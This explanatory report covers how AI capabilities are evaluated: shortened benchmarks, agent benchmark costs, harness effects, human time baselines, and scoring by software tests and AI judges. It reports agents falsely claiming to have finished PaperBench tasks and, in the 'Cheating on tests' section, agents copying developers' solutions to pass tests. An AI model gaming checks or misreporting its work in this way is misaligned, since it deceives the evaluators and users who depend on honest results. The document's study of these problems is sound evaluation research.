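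In adaptive testing, the evaluator tries to match tasks to the model by updating the estimate of θ after each answer and picking the most informative remaining task. This works only if the benchmark contains hard enough tasks whose difficulty is already known. Ling and colleagues add that testing one batch at a time takes longer, and that models are given different tasks, which makes their results harder to compare and reproduce.

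The best-known application of item response theory to AI benchmarks is *tinyBenchmarks* (2024), by Polo, Weber and colleagues. They shortened several benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. They fitted an item response model in which ability has several dimensions, used the estimated task properties to choose 100 anchors, and predicted each new AI model's chances of correctly answering the questions it had not been given. The final estimate combines the weighted score on the anchors with these predictions, relying more on the observed answers as their number grows. On average, the estimate was within about 2 percentage points of the accuracy on the full benchmark, and the error almost never exceeded 4 points.

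Most of this 140-fold cut comes from the size of MMLU. By the formula for random samples, about 330 random questions would give the same average error for a model with 70 percent accuracy, which is already a cut of more than 40-fold. Careful selection and prediction provide the remaining factor of about three. For these, Polo and colleagues relied on freely available answers from 395 models. For a new benchmark, somebody would first have to run many models on all the tasks, which adds to the fixed cost F.

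### Tests on newer and stronger models

Polo and colleagues selected questions using older models, tested these subsets on the newest quarter of the models, and found that most methods still worked well. On MMLU, the average error was 1.9 points for models released over about three weeks around the start of 2024. But models released so close together are usually similar, and Polo and colleagues warned that a rapid rise in capability could cause larger errors. They advised evaluators to update the subsets regularly.

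*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods of estimating full benchmark scores from fewer tasks, across 19 benchmarks. When the new models resembled those used to build the subset, testing them on a random sample of tasks and predicting the other results by regression beat most of the more elaborate methods. When the new models were stronger than any of those, accuracy fell markedly, and few methods did better than the plain average of a random sample. Zhang and colleagues conclude that prediction from fewer tasks fails for frontier models, where evaluators most need it.

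*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reached a similar result on seven datasets. It chose 10 percent of the tasks using models from the bottom half or the bottom 70 percent, then tested only the top 30 percent of models. Random sampling beat every method except one that Zhang and colleagues had introduced. That method also starts from a random sample and predicts the missing results, but it corrects the predictions using its errors on the sampled tasks. The correction helps when patterns from the earlier models don't hold for the new ones, although the method did worse than its rivals on models similar to the earlier ones.

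Other results are more favourable. *Zipbench* (2026) used the weaker three-quarters of a set of models to build subsets of tasks, then estimated the scores of the remaining models. Its own method was off by 3.2 points on average, tinyBenchmarks by 3.9 and Anchor Points by 8.7. *HoloCosm* (2026) used six weaker models to choose tasks for stronger ones. This worked better than choosing tasks at random on two benchmarks when the subset was very small, and about as well as random on a third.

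These findings conflict less than they seem to. An average error of 3 or 4 points is small for a rough score, but it is often larger than the gap between the best models, so it does not show that the subset can rank them. A new model's score is also much easier to estimate from a subset when the model is slightly better than its predecessors than when it is 3 units stronger. For a model expected to be a large advance, a random sample of a few hundred tasks seems safer, because the sample's error does not depend on how earlier models behaved. If the model passes nearly all the sampled tasks, the evaluator needs harder ones.

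### Why agent benchmarks shrink less

Shortening benchmarks would save the most money when testing agents, since a single run can cost hundreds of dollars. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) collected task-by-task results from eight benchmarks, covering 33 harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) and more than 70 model configurations. It kept only the tasks that earlier agents had passed 30 to 70 percent of the time. If all tasks discriminate equally well, these are the most informative, because P(1 − P), where P is the pass rate, lies between 0.21 and its maximum of 0.25.

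The filter removed 44 to 70 percent of the tasks in seven benchmarks, making them 1.8 to 3.3 times shorter. Hugging Face gives the range as 2 to 3.5 times. The short tests ranked agents much as the full ones did, with an average rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means the same order. The lowest correlation was 0.87, while some random subsets of the same size had correlations as low as 0.54. The method failed on the eighth benchmark, SciCode, where only four of 65 tasks were in the middle range.

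The reduction is smaller partly because agent benchmarks are already short. Five of the eight have fewer than 100 tasks, so they are shorter than MMLU after its 140-fold cut. The average correlation between agents' results on two tasks was also low, ranging from 0.03 to 0.30, so one task is a poor substitute for another. Results depend on the harness as well as the model, and patterns learned with old harnesses may not carry over to new ones. Finally, each attempt involves many steps that can go differently the next time, so a single pass or fail is noisy.

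The short tests predicted rankings better than absolute scores. When Ndzomga tested the method on agents with an unfamiliar harness, the best ways of selecting tasks still gave a rank correlation of 0.92 but explained only 65 percent of the variation in scores. He recommends that leaderboards based on short tests publish only rankings. The method also needs five to ten agents to complete the full benchmark first, and about fifteen for stable results. After a large jump in capability, evaluators have to run the full benchmark again, because tasks that half of the old agents passed may be easy for all the new ones.

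The filter ignores discrimination, which is how well a task separates strong agents from weak ones. A pass rate of 50 percent can mean that strong agents pass a task and weak ones fail, or that success is mostly luck. The filter can't tell these cases apart, a weakness that its good average results may hide. Estimating discrimination well takes results from more agents than most of these benchmarks have.

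Evaluators can also keep all the tasks and shorten each attempt. *EarlyEval* (2026) stops an agent's run once a program can predict the outcome, using reference answers and records of other agents' attempts. Combining this with dropping tasks can save more, but predictions based on older agents may again be wrong for a new agent that works differently.

### What a short test keeps and what it loses

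Short tests are good at separating models that differ a lot. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) measured the smallest gap in full-benchmark accuracy at which a short test ranks two models correctly at least 80 percent of the time. With ten questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, no method of selecting questions could rank models this reliably if they were less than 3.5 points apart. With 250 questions, the smallest detectable gap was 2 points or less on all the large benchmarks tested, and random sampling did about as well as careful selection.

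A buyer choosing among similar products needs a test that can distinguish models with close scores. Yauney and colleagues found that, among 32 models of the same size, 51 percent of pairs were within 5 points of each other on MMLU-Pro. A 25-question test could not reliably rank any of those pairs. Such a test can still have a high overall rank correlation with the full benchmark, because the correlation includes many easy comparisons between strong and weak models.

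A short test usually misses rare failures. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice on one medical question in 1,000. A benchmark of 14,000 questions would contain about 14 such failures, but a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about 90 percent of the time. A model that makes no dangerous errors on 100 questions could plausibly still make them on as many as 3 percent of questions overall. Anchor items do not solve this, because a failure that only the new model has does not appear in old models' results.

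Shortening a benchmark also makes results for subgroups less reliable. A 100-question version of MMLU has fewer than two questions per subject on average, and a model's score on two questions can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. An evaluator can estimate a subject score from the model's answers to other questions, but this assumes the model has the usual pattern of strengths. Polo and colleagues tested this on 40 models specialised in fields such as biology, finance and programming. Anchor questions chosen from patterns of right and wrong answers became noticeably less accurate, while those chosen with item response theory lost little accuracy.

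Methods that select tasks by past results also ignore what the tasks are about. If the same models pass a question on anatomy and one on contract law, these methods treat the questions as interchangeable, and the short test may drop one of the subjects. Experts would see this as a loss of content validity even if every score stayed the same. Perlitz and colleagues found that cutting examples within each of HELM's areas did little harm, whereas dropping whole areas made the rankings much less reliable. It therefore seems sensible to include at least some tasks from every area. The choice of metric also matters, as *HoloCosm* found that subsets chosen to preserve one metric often did worse than random ones on the benchmark's other metrics.

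All these studies judge a short test by how well it agrees with the long one, so a short test that reproduces the long test's faults still scores well. A random sample of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified would probably include about eight of the faulty tasks that OpenAI found. Hugging Face notes that an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the original airline tasks in TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Ndzomga's shortened version reproduces TAU-bench's ranking with a correlation of 0.94, but this doesn't show that the ranking reflects good customer service.

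Ndzomga argues that rankings are less vulnerable to such faults than scores, because an error that shifts every score equally leaves the order unchanged. This holds for a scoring rule that is equally lenient to every model, but memorised answers help only the models that have seen them. Selecting tasks for high discrimination could make this worse, because a leaked task that some models have memorised and others cannot solve separates them sharply and so looks worth keeping.

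Shortening a flawed test can still be worthwhile if the savings go towards fixing the flaw. In the earlier example of a model with 80 percent accuracy and a scoring rule that adds 5 points, cutting the test from 1,000 random tasks to 100 raises the typical total error only from 5.2 to 6.4 points. If the evaluator spends the savings on correcting the scoring rule, the error on 100 tasks falls to 4 points, which is lower than the original test's 5.2.

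## Running long, realistic tasks with AI agents

A test question usually covers one step of a job. To learn whether an AI system can do research or maintain software, an evaluator also has to see whether it plans sensibly, notices its mistakes and keeps making progress for hours. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) gave agents 20 machine-learning papers and asked them to reproduce the results without the original code. Most models often stopped early, claiming they had finished or met a problem they could not solve. OpenAI's o1 was ahead of human researchers at first but made little progress after the first hour. The humans overtook it after about a day, so a one-hour test would have led to the opposite conclusion about who was better at the job.

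Long tasks therefore cover more of the construct, but each observation costs more. In the cost model, the running cost r of a question is the cost of a single model call. For an agent, r includes many calls, a computer to work on and sometimes a graphics processor for experiments. The fixed cost F also grows, because somebody has to build the test environment and measure how well people do on the same tasks.

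### What the runs cost

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) reported their costs in unusual detail in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They tested 9 models on 9 benchmarks of web browsing, programming, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or a little under $2 each. A full pass through the cheapest benchmark cost $13 on average, while the most expensive, a set of web-browsing tasks, cost over $450. They did not run Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model in the study, on those tasks because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

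Running one benchmark's tasks in sequence could take weeks, so Kapoor and colleagues ran them in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines and finished in hours. They also wrote shared software for their leaderboard, HAL, because setting up a single benchmark could take a person a week.

Some of the money went on failures that reveal little about the agents. On three benchmarks, agents met an obstacle in the test environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40 percent of failed tasks. A realistic environment has more parts that can break, and an evaluator who looks only at final scores will mistake some of these breakdowns for a lack of ability.

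PaperBench costs far more per task. Starace and colleagues estimate that a 12-hour run of o1 on one paper uses about $400 of model calls, or $8,000 for all 20 papers. The papers have 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements in total, and an expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt. A small AI judge can do the grading for about $66 per paper, or $1,320 for the set, which is only 14 percent of the $9,320 total. At these prices, testing six models three times each would cost about $168,000, on top of the fixed cost of the rubrics, each of which took several weeks to write with help from one of the paper's authors.

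### Making long tasks cheaper

Starace and colleagues also released a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev. In the full test, a fresh computer runs the agent's code, and the judge checks whether it worked and whether the output matches the paper's results. Code-Dev skips this step, so the judge only reads the code. Agents no longer need a graphics processor, and Starace and colleagues expect runs could be half as long, which would cut their cost to $4,000. Grading falls to about $10 per paper.

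Code-Dev saves money but does not show whether an agent can replicate research. A high score shows that an agent writes code that looks right to an AI judge, but Starace and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully determine whether code is correct without running it. With the same harness, o1 scored 43.4 percent on Code-Dev and 24.4 percent on the full test. Its scores on the two versions correlated at 0.48, so one explains less than a quarter of the variation in the other. These figures cover only one model, so they do not show whether Code-Dev would rank models in the same order as the full test.

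*What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) cut the test further, using a small subset of Code-Dev and stopping agents after one hour because the PaperBench agents had gained little after that. The limit was reasonable for agents of that generation. But an agent that could keep improving for ten hours would get no credit for its progress after the first, and measuring sustained work is one of the main reasons to use long tasks.

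*MLS-Bench* shrinks its experiments more carefully, using only settings that reproduce the published ranking of existing methods. In each of its 140 tasks, an agent must improve one component of a machine-learning system, such as the training objective. The benchmark then tests the new method by training models with it, keeping the original scale where practical and otherwise reducing it as little as possible. The ranking check guards against small experiments in which a method wins only because it does not have to work at scale.

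Running all 140 tasks takes 704.7 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics processor, and costs about $1,760 at Hugging Face's assumed rate of $2.50 per hour. A 30-task version takes 99.2 hours and costs about $250. Neither cost includes the agent's own model calls.

MLS-Bench requires at least three known methods per task. Three methods can finish in six orders, so a setting with completely random results would still pass this check one time in six. Using more methods or repeating noisy experiments makes an accidental pass less likely. An evaluator could check Code-Dev similarly by running several agents on both versions and comparing the rankings, but would have to pay for the full test several times.

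### Average success and repeated success

An agent can take different steps each time it attempts a task, so it may pass once and fail on the next attempt. Running each task once gives an estimate of average success, but it does not show whether an agent that passes 60 percent of tasks would pass the same ones again.

*τ-bench* (2024), which introduced TAU-bench, proposes a measure called pass^k. This is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. Programmers more often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which makes sense when they can test several programs and keep one that works. An airline can't do that with a customer's booking. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate of its chance of succeeding k times out of k is

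c(c − 1)…(c − k + 1) / n(n − 1)…(n − k + 1).

An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts has an average success rate of 75 percent. The estimated chance that it succeeds twice in a row is (6 × 5)/(8 × 7), or 54 percent.

Hugging Face reports a TAU-bench result in which an agent passed 60 percent of tasks on a single run but only 25 percent on all eight runs. With a 60 percent chance of passing each task on each run, the agent would have passed only 1.7 percent of tasks all eight times, so it must have been dependable on some tasks and erratic on others. An agent that always passed a quarter of the tasks, and passed the rest slightly less than half the time, would produce about the same figures. A company could safely give such an agent that quarter of the work if it could identify those requests in advance.

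The example is old, and some of the failures may not have been the agent's fault. *SEATauBench* (2026) notes that TAU-bench's retail and airline tasks have since received several corrections. But the gap persists in newer models. On *E-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-step tool use, the best model, Kimi-K3, averaged a 73.8 percent success rate over three attempts. It passed 87.6 percent of tasks at least once but only 58.8 percent all three times, so on more than a quarter of the tasks it passed some attempts and failed others.

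Repeating every run is expensive. Hugging Face estimates that eight runs of everything in HAL would cost about $320,000. Whether repetition is worthwhile depends on the claim being made. For the agent above that always passes a quarter of tasks, running each of 50 tasks eight times estimates its average success with a standard error of 3.9 percentage points. Running each of 400 tasks once uses the same number of runs but gives a standard error of 2.4 points, because adding tasks also reduces the error from an unrepresentative selection. To estimate an average, evaluators should therefore add tasks if they are cheap to write, but only repeated runs can support a claim about consistency.

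Even repeating a task eight times tests only a narrow kind of reliability. On TAU-bench, the customer's request and the database stay the same across runs, and only the wording of the conversation varies. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) also varies the conditions and introduces faults, because software in real use sometimes breaks. Each added condition further multiplies the number of runs needed.

### The harness as part of the measurement

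An agent's score also depends on its harness. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is an extreme case. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7 percent with a standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's context management.

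With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so the model can build on earlier work. The table gives the scores, with the cost of each test in brackets.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
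| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

Astra did better with OpenAI's context management and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. OpenAI had seen a similar effect in July on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, when it enabled retained reasoning and compression (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

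ARC Prize argues that the two harnesses measure different things. The standard harness compares models from different companies through the same minimal interface. The other shows how well Astra performs with the features its provider designed for it, which is closer to what a customer using those features would get. Mixing up the two can badly distort a comparison. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people, including TNW's own reporters, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that harness, which was still a very large gain.

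A harness may suit some models better than others, so comparing models on a single harness could lead to the wrong conclusion about which is better. On web-browsing tasks, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better with a harness called BrowserUse and OpenAI models with one called SeeAct. On PaperBench, which tests how well agents replicate research, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0 percent and o1 scored 13.2 percent with a simple harness. When Starace and colleagues stopped agents from finishing early and told them to work in small steps, o1 scored 24.4 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 16.1 percent.

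Harness effects are not always this large. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do on their own, moved its evaluations to different software and compared five models on the same tasks using the old and new software. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), two models did significantly better with the old software, but the overall estimates changed by less than their margins of error. However, an evaluator can't know in advance whether the effect will be small, and testing every model with a second harness roughly doubles the cost of running the test.

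### Timing people on the same tasks

METR uses human working time to express how difficult a task is. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its main measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50 percent. To estimate it, METR fits a curve of the form

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log h − log t))),

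where t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response curve from the previous section, except that human time takes the place of a difficulty estimated from other models' answers. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* adds that METR ran each model about eight times on each task.

The method needs reliable measurements of how long people take, which are hard to get for long tasks. In January 2026, METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number expected to take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only 5 of those 31, one fewer than before, and used estimates for the others. Timing three people on an eight-hour task costs $3,600 at $150 an hour, a rate METR has assumed for skilled machine-learning work. Timing them on a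 task that takes four working weeks would cost $72,000, and some of them might fail the task.

The additional long tasks made METR's results more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimated horizon was 320 minutes, and the upper end of the margin of error fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR calculates these margins by resampling tasks and runs, so they do not cover errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans. If every estimate for a long task were twice the true time, a model whose horizon depended mainly on those tasks would appear to have about twice its true horizon. The margin of error would also shift upwards, and more runs would not reveal the error.

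Measured times have weaknesses as well. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR averages the human time for a task over successful attempts, which can make a hard task look shorter than it is because the people who struggled most are left out. However, METR thinks its times are probably too long for experts, since the people it tests know less about the task's background than a professional doing similar work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the sample of people is small and unrepresentative. He also points out that the tasks are unlike much real work, since a program can score them all and none involves working with other agents.

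PaperBench's human baseline shows how design choices affect comparisons between people and AI agents. Eight people who held or were studying for doctorates in machine learning made three attempts at each of four papers. After a week, Starace and colleagues extended only the best attempt at each paper. On three of the papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4 percent after 48 hours, compared with 26.6 percent for o1. The best of three attempts is a reasonable measure of what an expert can achieve, but it probably overstates the typical participant's lead over o1. Participants could also use AI assistants, so the baseline does not measure unaided human performance.

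Models soon became too capable for METR's enlarged task collection to measure well. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks, so too few unsolved ones remained to set an upper limit on its horizon. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the collection as nearly saturated.

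METR has since tried several replacements. In April 2026, it reported early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark of programming tasks that would take a person weeks, including rewriting a 16,000-line program. Its latest update, from November, is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks, again with estimated human times, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Such tasks address part of Witkin's objection, but they need human scorers, so the scoring cost g rises along with r.

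A human baseline can also come from work that people have already done. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model. METR concluded that each 1 percent improvement had cost about $2,500 of human work, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates. It then gave six models up to $10,000 per run to find further improvements. METR avoided paying people to repeat the work, but it considers the $2,500 figure very uncertain.

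### Who can afford to test

These costs limit who can check a developer's claims. Hugging Face notes that testing one agent on GAIA, a benchmark of web research and reasoning, can cost $2,829, more than some graduate students' annual travel budgets. If only AI companies can afford repeated runs of the most expensive benchmarks, most of the reliable evidence about their products will come from the companies themselves. OpenAI let Kapoor and colleagues test its models for free. Such help makes independent testing depend on the companies' cooperation, though it does not show that the results are biased. Even well-funded testers can face limits on access. Starace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, could not finish testing Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet because Anthropic limited how quickly they could send requests.

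Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, argues against waiting for testing to become cheaper. He estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year, so an $8,000 set of runs would cost between $9 and $890 a year later. But by then the capability would also be cheaper for everybody else, including people who might misuse it. Early tests are expensive, perhaps costing millions of dollars a year in total, but they give governments and companies some time to prepare.

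The argument is strongest for dangerous capabilities, where a late warning has little value. A hospital choosing an administrative assistant loses much less by waiting. Prices may also fall more slowly for agents, since Cottier's example is a set of science questions. That example covers only the price of model calls, and the wages of the people who provide human baselines will not fall by a factor of nine.

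Evaluators can avoid paying for the same run twice by sharing full records of it. They often publish only an average score, so the next group has to repeat the test to learn anything more. Hugging Face promotes a common format for full records, called Every Eval Ever, with tools that convert the output of popular testing software. Kapoor and colleagues have released all their HAL transcripts, which contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. Anybody can now apply a better scoring rule to those runs and pay only the scoring cost g. Kapoor and colleagues also found from the transcripts that one TAU-bench harness had included test tasks among its worked examples, and they discarded that harness's results.

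Sharing results lets evaluators use them more than once without dropping any tasks. Hugging Face claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods of shortening benchmarks combined. This seems too optimistic for agents, since dropping uninformative tasks can also halve the cost. Old records also cannot show how a new model behaves, and they may mislead if they omit the harness settings or if the provider has since changed the model behind the same name. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers do this without notice. Full transcripts can also reveal tasks and solutions to developers collecting training data, so a benchmark's owner may have to withhold the records of any tasks it wants to use again.

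## Scoring by software tests and AI judges

Much of the work people want from AI systems, such as repairing a program or replying to someone in distress, has no single right answer to check against. Evaluators can still score code cheaply by running tests on it. For other work, they can use an AI judge, usually giving it a reference answer or a rubric (a written list of scoring criteria). Both methods produce proxy scores, which stand in for an expert's judgment.

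### Passing tests and satisfying maintainers

A software test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A test costs almost nothing to repeat, but it checks only the behaviour its author thought to specify. Project maintainers also care whether a code change is readable and documented, and whether it breaks something elsewhere.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared scoring by software tests with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all of the developers' tests in 38 percent of its runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to add to the project. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one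 did not implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a submission that had passed. The agent had therefore done a good part of the work, though METR calls these estimates very rough.

This was a small study, and the reviewers did not work on the projects. A larger one, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified. ("PRs", or pull requests, are proposed changes to a project, and maintainers "merge" the ones they accept.) The maintainers reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 tasks, along with 47 of the original human changes, which the projects had accepted years before. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68 percent of the human changes, so their verdicts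 are a noisy standard.

To allow for this noise, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a model with 34 percent of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50 percent. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points higher on the automated tests than with maintainers, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points. The adjustment assumes that noise lowers the acceptance rates of AI-written and human-written code by the same proportion.

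The maintainers ignored missing tests, which favoured the models because this had been a fault in every passing submission that METR reviewed in 2025. Other features of the study put the models at a disadvantage. Each model had one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and can revise the work. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the automated tests, although OpenAI's audit had found that some tests reject correct work. When METR had maintainers review a small sample of failed changes, they found valid work on only one of 27 tasks, and correcting for that rate hardly affected the result.

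A SWE-bench Verified score is therefore reasonable evidence that a model can produce the specified behaviour, but it overstates how much of the model's work a project could use without revision. Evaluators cannot correct for this by subtracting 24 points from every score, because the gap varies by model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 produced almost the same number of changes that passed the tests (61 and 60), but METR found that GPT-5's code quality was much worse than the Anthropic models'.

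The study is less clear about progress over time, because its data fit both a widening and a constant gap between the test scores and the maintainer scores. The adjusted maintainer scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

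### Cheating on tests

Because a test checks only the result, an agent can sometimes pass without doing the task. In several runs of METR's 2025 study, agents found the developers' own solution online, and METR removed those runs from the analysis. The agents could not see the tests, so they could not easily write code just to pass them.

Cheating had a much larger effect on METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR put the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. The second figure is about 24 times the first, whereas the top of Claude Opus 4.6's wide margin of error was 13 times the bottom. METR did not consider the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust.

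Neither rule gives a good estimate of ability. If cheating counts as success, the model gets credit for tasks it may be unable to do. If it counts as failure, the model gets no credit for tasks it could have done honestly, although this may be the right rule for a buyer who needs the work done as instructed. Dropping the affected runs avoids both assumptions, but if a model cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard, the remaining tasks will make it look too capable. Under any of these rules, somebody has to check the runs for cheating, which adds to the scoring cost g that automated tests were supposed to reduce.

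### What happens in one judging call

AI judges can score work that no program can test. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, describes the simplest method. To have a school essay scored from 1 to 6, for example, the evaluator sends the judge model a single message containing an instruction to grade the essay, a description of what earns each score, the question the pupil answered, the essay and the required format for the reply. The model returns a score, which a program reads and stores. For the next essay, only the question and the essay change. Dev and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls how random their output is, to zero so that repeated calls would usually give the same score.

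An evaluator can instead ask the judge about one criterion at a time. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, tested how chatbots reply to people with psychosis, a condition in which a person loses touch with reality. They worked with clinicians to write seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply validates the user's delusion or fails to suggest professional help. In each call, the judge received instructions, one question, the user's message and the chatbot's reply, and had to explain its answer. Scoring 64 replies took 448 calls instead of 64, but the results show which criterion a reply failed.

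### RAND's autograders

Dev and colleagues compared AI judges with experts on four kinds of material: school essays, chatbot replies to harmful requests, written answers about biology, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier. They measured error as the average distance between a judge's score and the experts' score, expressed as a percentage of the scoring scale. The table shows the error for GPT-4.1 with three ways of using a rubric, and for people without expertise.

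| Material | Whole rubric in one call | Rubric split into separate criteria | Rubric rewritten by a model | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4% | 13.6% | 13.1% | 15.9% |
| Replies to harmful requests | 9.8% | 23.5% | 43.6% | not tested |
| Biology answers | 12.0% | 14.4% | 12.9% | 18.7% |
| DNA-ordering agents | 3.8% | 8.6% | 13.3% | not tested |

Scoring with the whole rubric in one call was best or nearly best on all four. Splitting the rubric helped some cheaper judges on the biology answers, where rubrics listed up to 22 required items. For example, it reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3 to 15.5 percent. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to keep track of many criteria at once.

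RAND's main result is that the simple method reduced errors by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline autograders. The reduction was 9 points on the DNA-ordering records and larger on the replies to harmful requests. But the baselines also used the whole rubric in one call and differed mainly in the model that applied it. On harmful requests, the baseline was Prometheus, a judge built from a much older and weaker model. The reduction is therefore mostly evidence that a better model makes a better judge. The comparisons within each row of the table are better evidence of how to use a rubric.

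The comparison with non-experts was a small pilot in which three administrative assistants scored 47 essays and three research assistants with at most introductory college biology scored 48 biology answers. After allowing for differences between individual graders, Dev and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than the non-experts' on essays and 1.5 points lower on biology, though the biology difference could easily be due to chance. They estimate that the AI judge required less than a thousandth as much time and money.

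This is good evidence for using an AI judge in place of untrained graders, though six people are too few to be conclusive. It does not show that the judge can replace experts, because the experts' scores were the standard and Dev and colleagues did not compare the judge's error with how much individual experts differed. The biology answers also came from Mistral-7B, a small, old model, and a stronger model's mistakes may be subtler and harder for a judge to detect.

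### How agreement varies with the criterion

A single agreement figure can hide large differences in how well an AI judge scores different qualities. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar et al., 2025) compared AI judges with experts and crowdworkers on many aspects of empathy in conversation. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) reports that agreement between experts and the AI judges ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects, measured by weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. An evaluator who averaged the 21 figures might conclude that the judge was fairly reliable and miss its weak agreement with experts on some aspects.

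Kumar and colleagues also found that the experts agreed with one another most on clear, observable behaviour, and that AI judges were generally reliable on the same aspects as the experts. On every aspect where experts agreed substantially, the AI judges matched them better than crowdworkers did. Low agreement between a judge and an expert may therefore mean that the criterion is vague, which a better judge would not fix.

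Reese and colleagues found a similar pattern in replies to people with psychosis. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an overall kappa of 0.75 with the scores that two people had agreed on, close to the 0.80 between those two people before they discussed their differences. Gemini agreed perfectly with the human scores on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help. The lowest kappa for any judge on any criterion was 0.34. The majority vote of three judges had a kappa of 0.74 overall, slightly worse than Gemini alone, and only 0.34 on whether a reply embellished the user's delusion. With only 64 replies, the figures for single criteria are imprecise. The human raters carefully followed clinicians' criteria but had no clinical training, so clinicians might have scored the replies differently.

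In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025), three clinicians with psychiatric training scored replies to 1,000 mental-health conversations from 1 to 5 on seven attributes. Each conversation had ten replies, one from a person and nine from AI models. Four AI judges scored the same replies. Badawi and colleagues averaged each responder's scores over all the conversations, then measured how consistently each judge and the clinicians ranked nine of the ten responders, on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency.

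Consistency was 0.85 to 0.95 on guidance and informativeness and 0.84 to 0.91 on empathy, although the judges scored the replies 0.6 to 0.8 points too high on empathy. Consistency was much lower on safety and relevance, at 0.26 to 0.73, and Badawi and colleagues conclude that evaluators cannot yet reliably automate scoring on these two.

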